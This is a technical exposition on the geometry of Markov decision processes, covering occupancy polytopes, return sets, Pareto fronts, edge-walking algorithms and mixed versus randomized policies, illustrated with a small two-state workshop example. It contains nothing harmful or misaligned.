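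The unichain condition, which is common in work on average costs, has a different purpose. It ensures that each stationary policy has one long-run distribution, whatever the starting state, by requiring the process to have a single recurrent class under every such policy. A recurrent class is a group of states that the process eventually enters, never leaves and keeps revisiting. The workshop violates the condition because an agent that rests at home and runs at the site stays forever wherever it starts. This causes no problem with discounting, because the flow equations contain the starting distribution. The unichain condition also does not rule out degeneracy. If both actions at the site led home, the workshop would be unichain, but an agent that rests at home would still spend none of its time at the site in the long run, so its choice there would not affect that policy's long-run distribution.

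### Degeneracy with a finite horizon

In a finite-horizon problem, the process stops after a fixed number of steps, and a policy may use a different rule at each step. The unknowns are the probabilities of each state-action pair at each step. Mifrani and Noll (2025) show in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* that the vertices correspond to all deterministic policies of this kind.

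A process is called regular if every policy reaches every state at every step. A regular process has no degenerate vertices, and each deterministic policy has its own vertex. Giving every state a positive starting probability does not guarantee regularity, because a policy can leave a state with zero probability at a later step. Suppose the workshop runs for two decisions and the agent may start in either state. There are 6 × 6 = 36 deterministic policies but only 26 vertices. For example, if the agent travels from home and runs at the site, it cannot be at home for the second decision, so policies that differ only in which of the three actions they choose there share a vertex.

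For processes that are not regular, Mifrani and Noll fix a default action in the states a policy cannot reach. Policies that differ only in such states are equivalent, and each equivalence class contains exactly one policy that follows the default. The 36 policies above include 26 of these representatives, one for each vertex.

The proof changes the transition probabilities slightly so that all are positive. The changed process is regular, and the vertices of its polytope match the deterministic policies one to one. As the changes shrink to zero, each vertex converges to a vertex of the original polytope. Every vertex of the original polytope is such a limit, so each has a basis with one action per state and step, even if it also has bases of other kinds. The workshop's table shows the same pattern in the discounted case, where "rest and travel" is an unusual basis for rest, but "rest and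 run" is another basis for the same vertex.

### Faces and neighbouring vertices

A face of the occupancy polytope is the set of occupancy measures that are optimal for some reward. Let v be the optimal values for this reward. The flow equations imply that a policy's shortfall from the optimum is

Σ x(s, a) [v(s) − r(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)],

where the outer sum runs over all pairs and the inner one over the next states s′. No bracket is negative, so the shortfall is zero exactly when the policy uses only pairs whose bracket is zero. Each face therefore consists of the occupancy measures that use only certain permitted actions, and it is itself the occupancy polytope of a smaller decision process in which the other actions are missing. Conversely, any choice of permitted actions, with at least one in each state, gives a face, because one can pay 0 for permitted actions and −1 for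 the rest.

The smallest face that contains a given x permits exactly the pairs that x uses. By the dimension formula, its dimension is the number of those pairs minus the number of states x visits. In the workshop, the best plan under the energy budget was (2/3, 0, 2/3, 2/3, 0). It uses three pairs in two states, so its smallest face is the edge between rest and run. The policy that travels, runs once, goes back and then crafts forever had the measure (0, 1/4, 1, 1/2, 1/4). It uses four pairs in two states, so its smallest face is the triangle with corners craft, run and shuttle.

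Two vertices are neighbours if an edge connects them. Between the two ends of an edge, the number of used state-action pairs exceeds the number of visited states by one, so exactly one visited state has two actions in use. The policies at the two ends therefore take different actions in that state and agree in every other state that either of them visits. Conversely, if two deterministic policies differ in only one state, the occupancy measures that use only their actions form a face with no other vertices. This face is an edge unless neither policy visits that state, in which case both policies correspond to the same vertex.

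All four vertices of the tetrahedron are neighbours. Even rest and shuttle can be treated as differing only in the action at home, because an agent that rests at home never reaches the site, so we can choose going back as its action there. In an example from Denardo and colleagues, the process has two states with two actions each, starts in either state with probability 1/2, and never leaves the state in which it starts. The polytope is a square. Policies that differ in one state are at neighbouring corners, and policies that differ in both are at opposite corners.

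Luo and Pappas prove the average-cost version by counting constraints. With X states and U actions in each state, two neighbouring vertices must both satisfy the same XU − 1 independent constraints with equality. Policies that differ in m visited states share only XU − m such constraints, so neighbouring vertices can differ in only one visited state.

### Pivots, policy iteration and the number of vertices

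The simplex method solves linear programs by moving from vertex to vertex along edges that improve the objective. Each step, called a pivot, exchanges one column of the basis for another. Mifrani and Noll show that, for finite horizons, changing one action of a deterministic policy corresponds to a pivot, which either moves to a neighbouring vertex or, at a degenerate vertex, stays in place.

A pivot that stays at the same vertex can still be useful. Suppose the goal is to make as many parts as possible, and the initial policy is to rest at home and go back from the site. Both states have value 0. At home, switching to craft would gain one part, and switching to travel would gain nothing. At the site, switching to run would gain six. If the simplex method takes the largest gain, it replaces "go back" with "run". The occupancy measure stays the same because the agent never reaches the site.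 But the value of the site rises to 12, so travelling from home is now worth ½ × 12 = 6 parts, and the next pivot moves along the edge from rest to run, the best vertex. The policy improvement method, also called policy iteration, first switches to craft at home and run at the site in the same round. In the second round, it replaces craft with travel and also reaches the run vertex.

If state s has k(s) actions, the number of vertices is at most the product of all the k(s), which is the number of deterministic stationary policies. The two numbers are equal if every policy visits every state. With 20 states and three actions in each, the product is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Wu and colleagues note that listing all of them may be impractical and use mixed-integer programming instead.

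A vertex has far fewer neighbours. In this example, there are only 20 × 2 = 40 ways to change one action of a given policy. Luo and Pappas use the same count, X(U − 1), to bound the number of neighbours on the Pareto front, the set of best trade-offs. The bound is correct if every policy visits every state, but it can fail at a degenerate vertex. Suppose an agent at home can rest or travel, and travelling takes it to one of two sites with equal probability. Each site has two actions, and both lead home. With three states and two actions in each, the bound is 3. But the polytope is a pyramid with a square base, and the vertex for resting at home is its tip. This vertex has four neighbours, one for each combination of actions at the two sites. The bound fails because four deterministic policies share the vertex, and it counts changes to only one of them.

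### Faces in general state spaces

*Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) extends the description of faces to state spaces that may be uncountable. Under every policy, the processes it covers take a finite expected time to reach a set of states in which nothing more happens. Discounted processes are a special case.

Let x be an occupancy measure. The smallest face of the polytope containing x consists of all occupancy measures y with y ≤ c x for some constant c. The relative interior of this face consists of those y that also satisfy x ≤ c y for a large enough c. To see why, note that y belongs to the face exactly when the segment from y to x can be extended slightly beyond x without leaving the polytope. The extended point x + ε(x − y), with ε > 0, automatically satisfies the flow equations, so it lies in the polytope if it is nonnegative, which means that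 y ≤ ((1 + ε)/ε) x.

With finitely many pairs, this condition only requires y to be zero wherever x is zero, but it requires more with infinitely many. Suppose a process starts in one of the states 1, 2, 3, …, each with positive probability, and stops after one action. In state i, the agent takes action b with probability 2⁻ⁱ under x and 1/2 under y. Both measures are positive on the same pairs, but the ratio of y to x is unbounded. For every ε > 0, the continued point therefore has a negative entry in some state, so y does not belong to the smallest face around x.

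Under a slightly stronger condition on the stopping time, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau also show that if this face has dimension p, then x is a convex combination of at most p + 1 deterministic measures. The converse in their theorem, that a combination of p + 1 deterministic measures always generates a face of dimension at most p, is false. The square of Denardo and colleagues is a counterexample. Its centre is the midpoint of two opposite corners, so p = 1, but the smallest face containing it is the whole square, which has dimension 2.

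### The value function polytope

The value function polytope is a different object from the occupancy polytope, despite the similar name. In *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning*, Dadashi, Bellemare and colleagues (2019) fix one reward and represent each stationary policy by its expected return from every possible starting state. Each policy is then a point with one coordinate per state rather than one per state-action pair.

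In the workshop, with parts as the only reward, the deterministic policies have these values:

| At home | At the site | Value of home | Value of site |
|---|---|---|---|
| rest | go back | 0 | 0 |
| rest | run | 0 | 12 |
| craft | go back | 2 | 1 |
| craft | run | 2 | 12 |
| travel | go back | 0 | 0 |
| travel | run | 6 | 12 |

Dadashi and colleagues prove that policies that agree in all states but one form a line segment, along which the values of all states move in the same direction or stay constant. For an agent that always travels from home, raising the probability of running at the site from 0 to 1 moves the values from (0, 0) to (6, 12). For an agent that always crafts at home, the same change moves them from (2, 1) to (2, 12).

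The set of all these points has flat sides, but it need not be convex. In the workshop, the value of home can exceed 2 only if the agent travels, and it is then at most half the value of the site. The point (4, 6.5), halfway between (2, 1) and (6, 12), violates this limit, so no stationary policy has those values. The set has an inward corner at (2, 4), the values of an agent that always crafts at home and runs at the site with probability 3/7. No deterministic policy has these values. The deterministic policy "craft and run" has values (2, 12), which lie partway along a side.

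A mixed policy does reach (4, 6.5). If the agent tosses a fair coin at the start and then either always crafts at home and goes back from the site, or always travels and runs, its expected return is 4 from home and 6.5 from the site. A randomized stationary policy can match either number but not both. This difficulty does not arise for the occupancy polytope because its starting distribution is fixed.

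## The set of achievable expected-return vectors

The return set contains every expected-return vector that some policy achieves. Returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so a single matrix maps the occupancy polytope onto the return set, and the return set is also a polytope. A corner of the occupancy polytope may not map to a corner of the return set. In the workshop example, the tetrahedron maps to a triangle, and the "craft" corner maps to a point inside it.

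### The image of the occupancy polytope

Write the rewards as a matrix R with one row per metric and one column per state-action pair. A policy with occupancy measure x then has the return vector Rx. In the workshop, with the columns in the order rest, craft, travel, run, go back, the rows of R are

parts: (0, 1, 0, 6, 0),

energy: (0, 1, 0, 3, 6).

The occupancy polytope contains exactly the occupancy measures of policies, so the return set consists of all vectors Rx with x in this polytope.

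The main theorem is that the return set is a polytope, the convex hull of the returns of the deterministic stationary policies, and that each of its vertices is the return of such a policy. To prove it, let x₁, …, xₖ be the vertices of the occupancy polytope. Every occupancy measure is a convex combination λ₁x₁ + … + λₖxₖ, and since R is linear, its return is λ₁Rx₁ + … + λₖRxₖ. Conversely, every convex combination of the Rxᵢ is the return of the corresponding combination of the xᵢ. The return set is therefore the convex hull of Rx₁, …, Rxₖ. Each Rxᵢ is the return of a deterministic stationary policy because each xᵢ is the occupancy measure of one. A vertex of the hull is not a convex combination of other points in it, so it must be one of the Rxᵢ.

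Li and colleagues prove the theorem this way. They assume that every state has a positive starting probability, but the proof doesn't use this assumption, so the theorem also applies to the workshop, where the agent never starts at the site. Luo and Pappas prove the same result for long-run average costs under the unichain condition.

In the workshop, the return set is the convex hull of (0, 0), (2, 2), (6, 3) and (0, 4). This is a triangle with corners at rest, run and shuttle. Three inequalities describe it:

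- parts ≥ 0;
- energy ≥ ½ parts;
- parts + 6 × energy ≤ 24.

Craft returns (2, 2) and satisfies all three strictly, so it lies in the interior.

### Lost vertices

Craft is a vertex of the occupancy polytope, but its return is a convex combination of the other three:

(2, 2) = 5/12 (0, 0) + 1/3 (6, 3) + 1/4 (0, 4).

Because this return is in the interior of the triangle, no nonzero weight vector makes craft optimal.

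A reward of 1 for crafting and 0 for everything else makes craft the only optimal policy, but this reward is not a weighted sum of parts and energy. If the workshop also tracked handmade parts (those made by crafting), the four returns would be (0, 0, 0), (2, 2, 2), (6, 3, 0) and (0, 4, 0). The return set would again be a tetrahedron, with craft at one corner. Ignoring the third metric flattens this tetrahedron into a triangle with craft in its interior.

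A vertex can also map to a boundary point that is not a corner. If each craft used half a unit of energy, craft would return (2, 1), a point on the side between rest and run. It would be optimal for the weights (1, −2), but only in a tie with rest and run. Two vertices can also map to the same point. If each craft made three parts for one and a half units of energy, craft and run would both return (6, 3).

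Every face of the return set comes from a face of the occupancy polytope, although a vertex of the polytope may not map to a vertex of the return set. The score w · Rx is linear in x, so the occupancy measures whose returns maximize this score form a face of the polytope. The sides of the triangle come from the tetrahedron's edges between rest, run and shuttle. The tetrahedron's other three edges meet at craft and map to segments that meet at (2, 2).

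### The Pareto front

Most work on multiple objectives looks for the Pareto front rather than the whole return set. The front consists of the achievable return vectors that no other achievable vector dominates. One vector dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one, so the front is defined only once each metric has a preferred direction.

Suppose the objectives are to make more parts and use less energy. Craft's return of (2, 2) is not on the front, because the best plan under the energy budget makes four parts for the same two units of energy. The front is the edge from (0, 0) to (6, 3). For every other point of the triangle, some point on this edge has the same number of parts and less energy. Along the edge, more parts always require more energy.

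Other preferences give other fronts:

| Parts | Energy | Pareto front |
|---|---|---|
| more is better | less is better | edge from (0, 0) to (6, 3) |
| more is better | more is better | edge from (6, 3) to (0, 4) |
| less is better | more is better | the point (0, 4) |
| less is better | less is better | the point (0, 0) |

Together, these four fronts still don't cover the whole boundary. The side from (0, 0) to (0, 4) belongs to none of them, except for its endpoints. For example, the return (0, 2), two units of energy and no parts, is on the boundary but isn't on the front for any preferences of this kind. An agent that must hit a target return therefore needs the whole return set.

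The front also depends on the starting distribution, and parts trade off against energy only when the agent starts at home. From the site, the deterministic stationary policies have returns (12, 6), (0, 6), (1, 7) and (0, 8). If the goal is to make more parts and use less energy, the front is the single point (12, 6), because running forever makes the most parts and uses the least energy.

A return vector is on the front exactly when it is optimal for some weight vector whose components all have the preferred sign. Mifrani and Noll derive this for finite-horizon processes from a theorem of Evans and Steuer about linear programs with several objectives. The "if" direction is easy, since any vector that dominated the optimal one would have a strictly higher score under the same weights.

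For the other direction, flip the signs of the unwanted metrics so that higher values are always better, and let g be a point on the front. Maximize y₁ + … + y_d over all achievable vectors y with yᵢ ≥ gᵢ for every i. Only g satisfies these constraints, because any other such vector would dominate it. By linear programming duality, there are multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that g maximizes the sum of (1 + λᵢ) yᵢ over the whole return set, where every weight 1 + λᵢ is at least 1.

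The proof relies on the flat sides of the return set. If the set were a disc and higher values of both metrics were better, the topmost point would be on the Pareto front, but it would be optimal only when the horizontal metric had zero weight.

With three or more metrics, the front need not be made up of facets, the faces one dimension below the polytope itself. Li and colleagues give a test that uses the facets' outward normals. A face is on the front exactly when some nonnegative combination of the normals of the facets that contain it has only positive components. Consider a prism of points (x, y, z) with nonnegative components, x + z ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1, where larger values of each component are better. The facets x + z = 1 and y = 1 have the normals (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Neither facet is on the front, because each normal contains a zero. The normals add up to (1, 1, 1), so the edge where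 the two facets meet is on the front. This edge runs from (1, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 1) and is the whole front.

The edge between two neighbouring Pareto-optimal vertices is on the front only if a single vector of positive weights makes both vertices optimal, so knowing which vertices are on the front is not enough to draw it. Luo and Pappas wrongly state that this edge is always on the front. In a process with one state and three actions whose costs are (0, 3), (1, 1) and (3, 0), no action dominates another and all three are neighbours. But the midpoint between (0, 3) and (3, 0) is (1.5, 1.5), which is worse than (1, 1) on both costs.

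### One weight vector at a time

The simplest way to compute the return set is to repeatedly choose a weight vector w and solve the resulting single-reward problem. Each solution gives an achievable return vector and the maximum m of w · v over all achievable return vectors v. The convex hull of the return vectors found so far contains only achievable points, so it is an inner approximation of the return set. The inequalities w · v ≤ m hold for every achievable point, so together they define an outer approximation.

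In the workshop, maximizing the weighted return for the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) gives run, shuttle and rest, respectively, so the inner approximation is already the whole triangle. Even with (−1, 0) as a fourth weight vector, the outer approximation is still the rectangle with 0 ≤ parts ≤ 6 and 0 ≤ energy ≤ 4, which has twice the triangle's area and leaves points such as (5, 1) undecided. The next two weight vectors are perpendicular to the triangle's sloping sides. For (1, −2), the largest achievable score is 0, but (5, 1) would score 3, so that point isn't achievable. For (1, 6), the largest score is 24. After these two problems are solved, the inner and outer approximations coincide.

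Optimizing for a fixed list of weight vectors can miss vertices of the achievable set. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (Yang, 2026) gives an example with the returns (0, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 2). For each of the four weight vectors with entries 1 or −1, one of the first two returns is optimal. The third return is also a vertex, and it is optimal for the weights (1, 0).

Yang therefore chooses weights from the hull of the vertices found so far. For each facet of this hull, the algorithm maximizes in the direction of the outward normal. If it finds a vertex beyond the facet, it adds that vertex to the hull. Otherwise, the facet belongs to the true polytope. The algorithm breaks ties in a fixed order of the metrics so that each solution is a vertex, and it stops when it has confirmed every facet. In two dimensions, each maximization either adds a vertex or confirms an edge,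 so the number of maximizations is at most about twice the number of vertices.

Yang also measures the loss from stopping early. For weights between −1 and 1, the largest loss from using only the policies found so far equals the distance from the inner approximation to the farthest vertex, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences between components. In the workshop example, if shuttle has not been found, the distance from its vector (0, 4) to the hull of the other policies is 4. The weights (−1, 1) produce this loss, because shuttle scores 4 and no other policy scores more than 0. Omitting only craft causes no loss.

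Optimistic linear support (OLS) is a widely used method for finding vertices of the Pareto front. At each step, it tries the weight vector for which the current set of policies might improve the most. Li and colleagues point out that OLS does not find the faces between these vertices. With two objectives, sorting the vertices and joining consecutive ones recovers the faces, but finding the right faces takes more work with three or more.

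### A recursion over sets

Another method computes a return set for every starting state. Let Z(s) be the set of expected-return vectors that policies achieve from state s. An agent in state s chooses an action a, receives r(s, a), and then continues from the next state s′ with some vector in Z(s′). Allowing randomization between actions gives

Z(s) = the convex hull, over all actions a, of r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Z(s′).

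The sum of sets contains every vector obtained by choosing one point from each Z(s′) and averaging the points, with the transition probabilities as weights. This is a Bellman equation with sets in place of numbers and a convex hull in place of the maximum. Averaging the sets Z(s) in the same way, with weights μ(s), gives the return set for the starting distribution μ.

The workshop has two such equations:

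Z(home) = the convex hull of ½ Z(home), (1, 1) + ½ Z(home) and ½ Z(site),

Z(site) = the convex hull of (6, 3) + ½ Z(site) and (0, 6) + ½ Z(home).

The solution for home is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (6, 3) and (0, 4). For the site, it is the triangle with corners (12, 6), (0, 6) and (0, 8).

We can find these sets by starting with the single point (0, 0) in both states and applying the equations repeatedly. After k rounds, each set contains the returns that are possible in k steps. For home, the first round gives the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The second gives the triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 1.5) and (0, 3), and the third gives a pentagon with corners (0, 0), (4.5, 2.25), (3, 3), (0.25, 3.25) and (0, 3). The corner (0.25, 3.25) comes from travelling, going back and then crafting. Crafting helps here because the agent has only one step left, but no corner of the final triangle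 involves crafting.

No reward component exceeds 6 in absolute value, so the rewards after step k change a discounted total by at most 12/2ᵏ. After ten rounds, the sets are therefore accurate to about 0.012 in each metric.

The recursion allows policies with memory, such as "craft once, then rest forever". These policies do not enlarge the return set, but they make it harder to extract a simple policy from the recursion. Mifrani and Noll cite Mifrani's earlier result that, for finite horizons, some solutions of the vector-valued equations do not come from any policy that depends only on the state and the step. Li and colleagues trace the dynamic programming approach to White (1982) and note that its set of candidate policies grows exponentially with the horizon.

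### Walking along the edges

A third method starts at one vertex and moves from neighbour to neighbour. In any polytope, every point equals a given vertex plus nonnegative multiples of the edge directions at that vertex. The matrix R preserves such sums, so the shape of the return set around a corner depends only on the returns of the neighbouring vertices of the occupancy polytope. If every state has a positive starting probability, these neighbours are the deterministic policies that differ from the current one in a single state.

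The algorithm of Li and colleagues uses this to compute the Pareto front:

1. Choose any positive weights and solve one single-reward problem. The optimal deterministic policy is the first entry in a queue.
2. Take a policy from the queue and evaluate all policies that differ from it in one state.
3. Discard any of these neighbours that another neighbour dominates, and compute the faces that meet at the current policy in the convex hull of the remaining returns.
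4. Test the faces with the normal-vector criterion, from the largest dimension down to edges. Add those that pass to the front and put their new vertices in the queue.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

The search reaches the whole front because any two of the front's vertices are connected by edges that also lie on the front. If the search skipped the test in step 4 and kept dominated neighbours, it would cover the entire boundary of the return set. In the workshop, the neighbours of "travel and run" return (0, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4), so the hull immediately gives both sides of the triangle that meet at (6, 3).

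The assumption about the starting distribution matters here, unlike in the theorem about the return set. Suppose the search in the workshop begins with "rest at home, go back from the site", which is optimal from home for the weights (1, −3). Its neighbours have returns (0, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4). Run is missing because reaching it requires changes in both states. If the aim is more parts and less energy, the search would mistake the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2) for part of the front. If the site has even a small starting probability, "rest at home, run at the site" is the better policy. Its neighbours include "travel and run", so the search finds the correct edge.

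Li and colleagues also prove that the policies at the two ends of an edge of the return set differ in exactly one state for almost all transition probabilities and rewards. Exceptions require rewards that line up exactly. For example, in the two-state process whose occupancy polytope is a square, if one action in each state earns (0, 0) and the other earns (1, 1), the return set is a segment whose end policies differ in both states.

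By the paper's operation counts, solving one single-reward problem with S states and A actions per state takes on the order of S⁴A + S³A² steps, and evaluating one policy on D metrics takes S³D. Evaluating all S(A − 1) neighbours of a policy therefore takes about S⁴AD steps, which is no fewer than solving a single-reward problem unless there are many actions. The saving over OLS must come mainly from the geometry. OLS compares each new vertex with all earlier ones and computes its next weights from a growing hull, whereas edge walking needs only a small hull around each vertex. The paper concludes that its algorithm is more efficient than OLS in all cases, but these counts don't show that.

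### Experiments with edge walking

Li and colleagues first compared their edge-walking algorithm with an exhaustive search, which evaluates every deterministic policy, computes the hull of the undominated returns and extracts the front. The test problems had three metrics, five or eight states, and five to seven actions. Edge walking found every face of the front on every problem, and its running time stayed manageable, while the exhaustive search's rose steeply. With A actions and S states there are A^S deterministic policies, so this count grows exponentially with the number of states, although the paper describes the rise in running time as exponential in the number of actions. With eight states, going from five to seven actions raises the number of policies from 390,625 to 5,764,801, or about fifteenfold.

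The comparison with OLS used four metrics and again five or eight states. Both methods were fast on the smallest problems, but OLS slowed down much more as the problems became slightly larger. In another test, an agent moved around a grid with random rewards in each cell, as in the deep-sea treasure benchmark. Edge walking was faster at every grid size. The grids were small to keep OLS's running time manageable.

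These results support the algorithm for small problems with known transition probabilities. If an agent has to estimate these probabilities from experience, errors in evaluating the neighbours can shift the front. Li and colleagues leave this case to future work.

Mifrani and Noll adapted an older vertex search by Ecker and Kouada to finite-horizon processes. Their algorithm also moves between neighbouring vertices, but it tests each new vertex with a linear program that searches for a direction that improves some metric without worsening another. If one exists, it can be scaled up indefinitely, so the program has no finite optimum. If none exists, the optimum is zero and the vertex is Pareto optimal. A second linear program finds positive weights for which the corresponding policy is optimal.

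They tested the algorithm on the design of a system with two components, each with a list of options that differ in cost and reliability. The reward for an option has two parts, its negative cost and the logarithm of its reliability. The logarithm turns the product of the components' reliabilities into a sum. The process designs one component at each of two steps, in random order. They ran 100 random instances for each of nine combinations of list lengths, with a correlation of 0.7 between cost and reliability.

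In this family of problems, increasing the number of options per component from five to 100 raised the number of deterministic policies from 625 to 100 million, but the average number of Pareto-optimal policies rose only from 12.5 to 30.7.

The number of corners is even smaller than these counts. Mifrani and Noll list ten efficient policies for one instance with five options per component. These policies have seven distinct expected returns, of which four are corners and the other three are midpoints between corners, apart from rounding. The midpoints arise because each component comes first with probability 1/2. If a policy uses one rule at the first step and another at the second, its expected return is halfway between those of always using the first rule and always using the second. Changing the rule between steps therefore never creates a new corner, although each of these policies is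 a vertex of the occupancy polytope.

### Average costs and a remote sensor

Luo and Pappas give an example with average costs in which the search for neighbours is very simple. A sensor observes a noisy physical system and decides at each step whether to send its estimate to a receiver. Each transmission succeeds with a fixed probability. The two costs are the average estimation error at the receiver and the average number of transmissions per step. The state of the decision process is the time since the last successful transmission, up to a maximum.

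An earlier result shows that, for any fixed penalty per transmission, a threshold policy is optimal if enough transmissions get through. Such a policy transmits exactly when the time since the last success has reached the threshold. Every vertex of the Pareto front is therefore attained by a threshold policy. In general, a policy has one neighbour for each state in which the sensor could change its action, but following the front only requires evaluating the thresholds one step higher and one step lower. This gives the exact front without solving any optimization problems.

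The numerical example uses a pendubot, a two-link robot arm with a motor at only one joint. When 30% of transmissions succeed, a single vertex is optimal for every price between 108.7 and 178.1. A method that tries one price after another would keep finding the same policy in this range.

Luo and Pappas also consider nonlinear costs. For example, if frequent transmission wears out the hardware, the total cost may rise faster than the number of transmissions. As long as the overall cost increases whenever either component does, every optimal policy is on the Pareto front, because a policy that dominated it would have a lower overall cost. In the pendubot example, they use a penalty that rises steeply when the sensor transmits in about 60% of steps. The optimum then lies partway along an edge of the front, whereas with a linear cost some vertex is always optimal.

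### How many return vectors there are

The return set can have far fewer corners than there are deterministic stationary policies. Yang gives a construction with a single metric. After one step with no reward, the process reaches state i with probability 2ⁱ⁻¹/(2ᵐ − 1), for i = 1, …, m. There the agent chooses to earn 0 or 1, and the process ends. A deterministic policy selects the states in which to earn 1, and its expected return is the total probability of those states. The probabilities are proportional to 1, 2, 4 and so on, and different sets of these numbers have different sums, so the 2ᵐ policies all have different returns.

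Of these returns, only 0 and 1 are vertices, because the return set is the segment between them. With m = 10, there are 1,024 distinct returns and two vertices. Discounting only shortens the segment.

A second metric adds only a few corners. Suppose the agent in state i chooses between (0, 0) and (1, i). The 2ᵐ deterministic returns are still distinct because they already differ in the first metric. The return set is now a sum of m segments with different directions, so it is a polygon with two sides parallel to each segment and 2m corners in total. For m = 10, only 20 of the 1,024 deterministic returns are corners.

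With more metrics, the return of every deterministic policy can be a vertex. In another construction by Yang, the agent passes through d states in a row. In the i-th state, it chooses to earn either one unit of metric i or nothing. The return set is a d-dimensional cube, and the return of each of the 2ᵈ deterministic policies is a different vertex. Discounting makes the cube a box with unequal sides but doesn't change the number of vertices.

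Two metrics can also produce many corners if the network of states is more complicated. Yang uses results by Carstensen and by Gajjar and Radhakrishnan on shortest paths in networks whose edge weights depend on a parameter. The number of different shortest paths that arise as the parameter varies can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the network, and each path gives a corner of a two-dimensional return set. So even with two metrics, no algorithm that lists all the corners can run in polynomial time on every problem.

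Yang proves that an agent must store one complete policy per corner to be optimal for every weight vector. In the workshop, these policies are rest, run and shuttle. If the agent only has to decide in advance which first actions to keep available, it may need far fewer actions than there are corners. A menu of first actions preserves the optimal return for every weight vector exactly when the policies that start with those actions reach every corner. In the workshop, the agent can drop craft from its menu and keep rest and travel, since travel is the first step of both run and shuttle. In the cube, a single first action that leads to the d states is enough to preserve all 2ᵈ corners. Yang shows that checking whether a given menu is sufficient is coNP-complete when the number of metrics may grow, so the problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

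The return set has a short description even when it has very many corners. It is the set of vectors Rx where x satisfies the flow equations and x ≥ 0. With 20 states and three actions in each, this description has 60 unknowns and 20 equations. A linear program can use it directly to maximize a weighted sum of the returns or check whether a particular vector is achievable, without listing the corners.

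## Mixtures of policies and points between the vertices

Deterministic stationary policies reach only the vertices of the occupancy polytope. An agent can reach every other point by randomizing, either with a mixed policy, which draws a deterministic stationary policy once at the start, or with a randomized stationary policy, which draws an action at every visit to a state. Every mixed policy has the same occupancy measure as some randomized stationary policy, and vice versa. But the two policies use different probabilities, and their returns in a single run can be very different.

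### Two ways to reach (2, 2)

Craft returns (2, 2), a point inside the workshop's triangle. An agent that never crafts can reach the same point by drawing rest with probability 5/12, run with probability 1/3 and shuttle with probability 1/4. The expected counts under this mixed policy are the averages of the three policies' counts:

5/12 (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) + 1/3 (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) + 1/4 (0, 0, 4/3, 0, 2/3) = (5/6, 0, 2/3, 1/3, 1/6).

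The expected return is 6 × 1/3 = 2 parts for 3 × 1/3 + 6 × 1/6 = 2 units of energy.

A randomized stationary policy has the same occupancy measure. Home has 3/2 discounted visits and the site has 1/2, so dividing each entry by the visits to its state gives this rule:

- at home, rest with probability 5/9 and travel with probability 4/9;
- at the site, run with probability 2/3 and go back with probability 1/3.

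Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove that this conversion works for every mixed policy. The flow equations are linear, so a weighted average of solutions is also a solution, and the recovery formula turns it into a stationary policy.

Syed and colleagues needed the result for apprenticeship learning, where an agent watches an expert and must do at least as well as the expert under a reward it doesn't know. An earlier algorithm solves one single-reward problem per round and returns a mixed policy that gives every round's solution the same weight. Averaging the solutions' occupancy measures instead gives a single stationary policy with the same guarantee. Syed and colleagues prefer this because stationary policies are simpler to describe and behave more naturally. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) uses the same conversion.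 Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, however, like mixed policies because they are easy to run, since the agent makes one random draw and then follows a fixed rule.

The conversion is needed because using the mixing weights directly as action probabilities gives a different return. Run and shuttle both begin by travelling, so the agent would travel from home with probability 1/3 + 1/4 = 7/12. Run has 4/7 of that weight, so the agent would run at the site with probability 4/7. It would then make 240/169 discounted visits to home and 98/169 to the site, for a return of about (1.99, 2.49), which uses too much energy.

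The error comes from treating a mixing weight, which is a share of the draws, as an action probability, which is a share of the discounted visits to a state. Rest makes two discounted visits to home, shuttle makes 4/3 and run makes one, so rest's 5/12 of the draws becomes 5/9 of the visits to home. At the site, run makes one discounted visit and shuttle makes 2/3, so run's 4/7 of the draws that reach the site becomes 2/3 of the visits there.

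A maximizer stays optimal however it randomizes among optimal actions. In *Linear Dependence of Stationary Distributions in Ergodic Markov Decision Processes*, Ortner proves this for long-run average rewards, provided that under every policy the agent can get from any state to any other. He also shows that the result fails for policies that merely have equal rewards. Suppose an agent alternates between two states whatever it does, and in each state one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. A policy that earns 1 only in the first state averages 1/2, as does one that earns 1 only in the second. If the agent takes each state's action from the policy that earns 1 there, it averages 1. An agent that must average exactly 1/2 therefore can't freely combine actions from policies that meet its target.

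Mixed and randomized stationary policies also differ in whether they reuse a random draw. Denardo and colleagues recall that an agent can reproduce any randomized stationary policy exactly by making a separate draw for every state and step in advance, then following the resulting deterministic rule, which depends on the step number. If the agent instead draws one deterministic stationary policy at the start, it reuses the same draw at every visit to a state.

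### Splitting a policy at one state

The conversion also works in reverse, from action probabilities to mixing weights. In the simplest case, a policy randomizes in only one state.

Let π be a randomized stationary policy with occupancy measure x, and let y be a state that it visits. For each action a that π may take at y, let πₐ be the policy that always takes a at y and otherwise copies π. Write qₐ for the discounted number of visits that πₐ makes to y. Then x is the weighted average of the occupancy measures of the policies πₐ, with weights

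λ(a) = x(y, a) / qₐ.

These weights are the only ones possible. Among these policies, only πₐ uses the pair (y, a), and it does so qₐ times. The mixture therefore uses the pair λ(a) qₐ times, which must equal x(y, a), so λ(a) = x(y, a)/qₐ. All the policies behave alike until they first reach y, so each of them reaches it and qₐ > 0.

To show that these weights work, let λ(a) be proportional to π(a | y)/qₐ, scaled so that the weights sum to 1, and let z be the resulting weighted average of the occupancy measures. As an average of solutions, z solves the flow equations, so we can recover a policy from it. In every state other than y, all the component policies choose actions with π's probabilities, so the recovered policy does too. At y, action a accounts for λ(a) qₐ visits, which is proportional to π(a | y). The recovered policy therefore agrees with π at every state with positive occupancy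 under z, so z = x. It follows that λ(a) qₐ = x(y, a), and so λ(a) = x(y, a)/qₐ.

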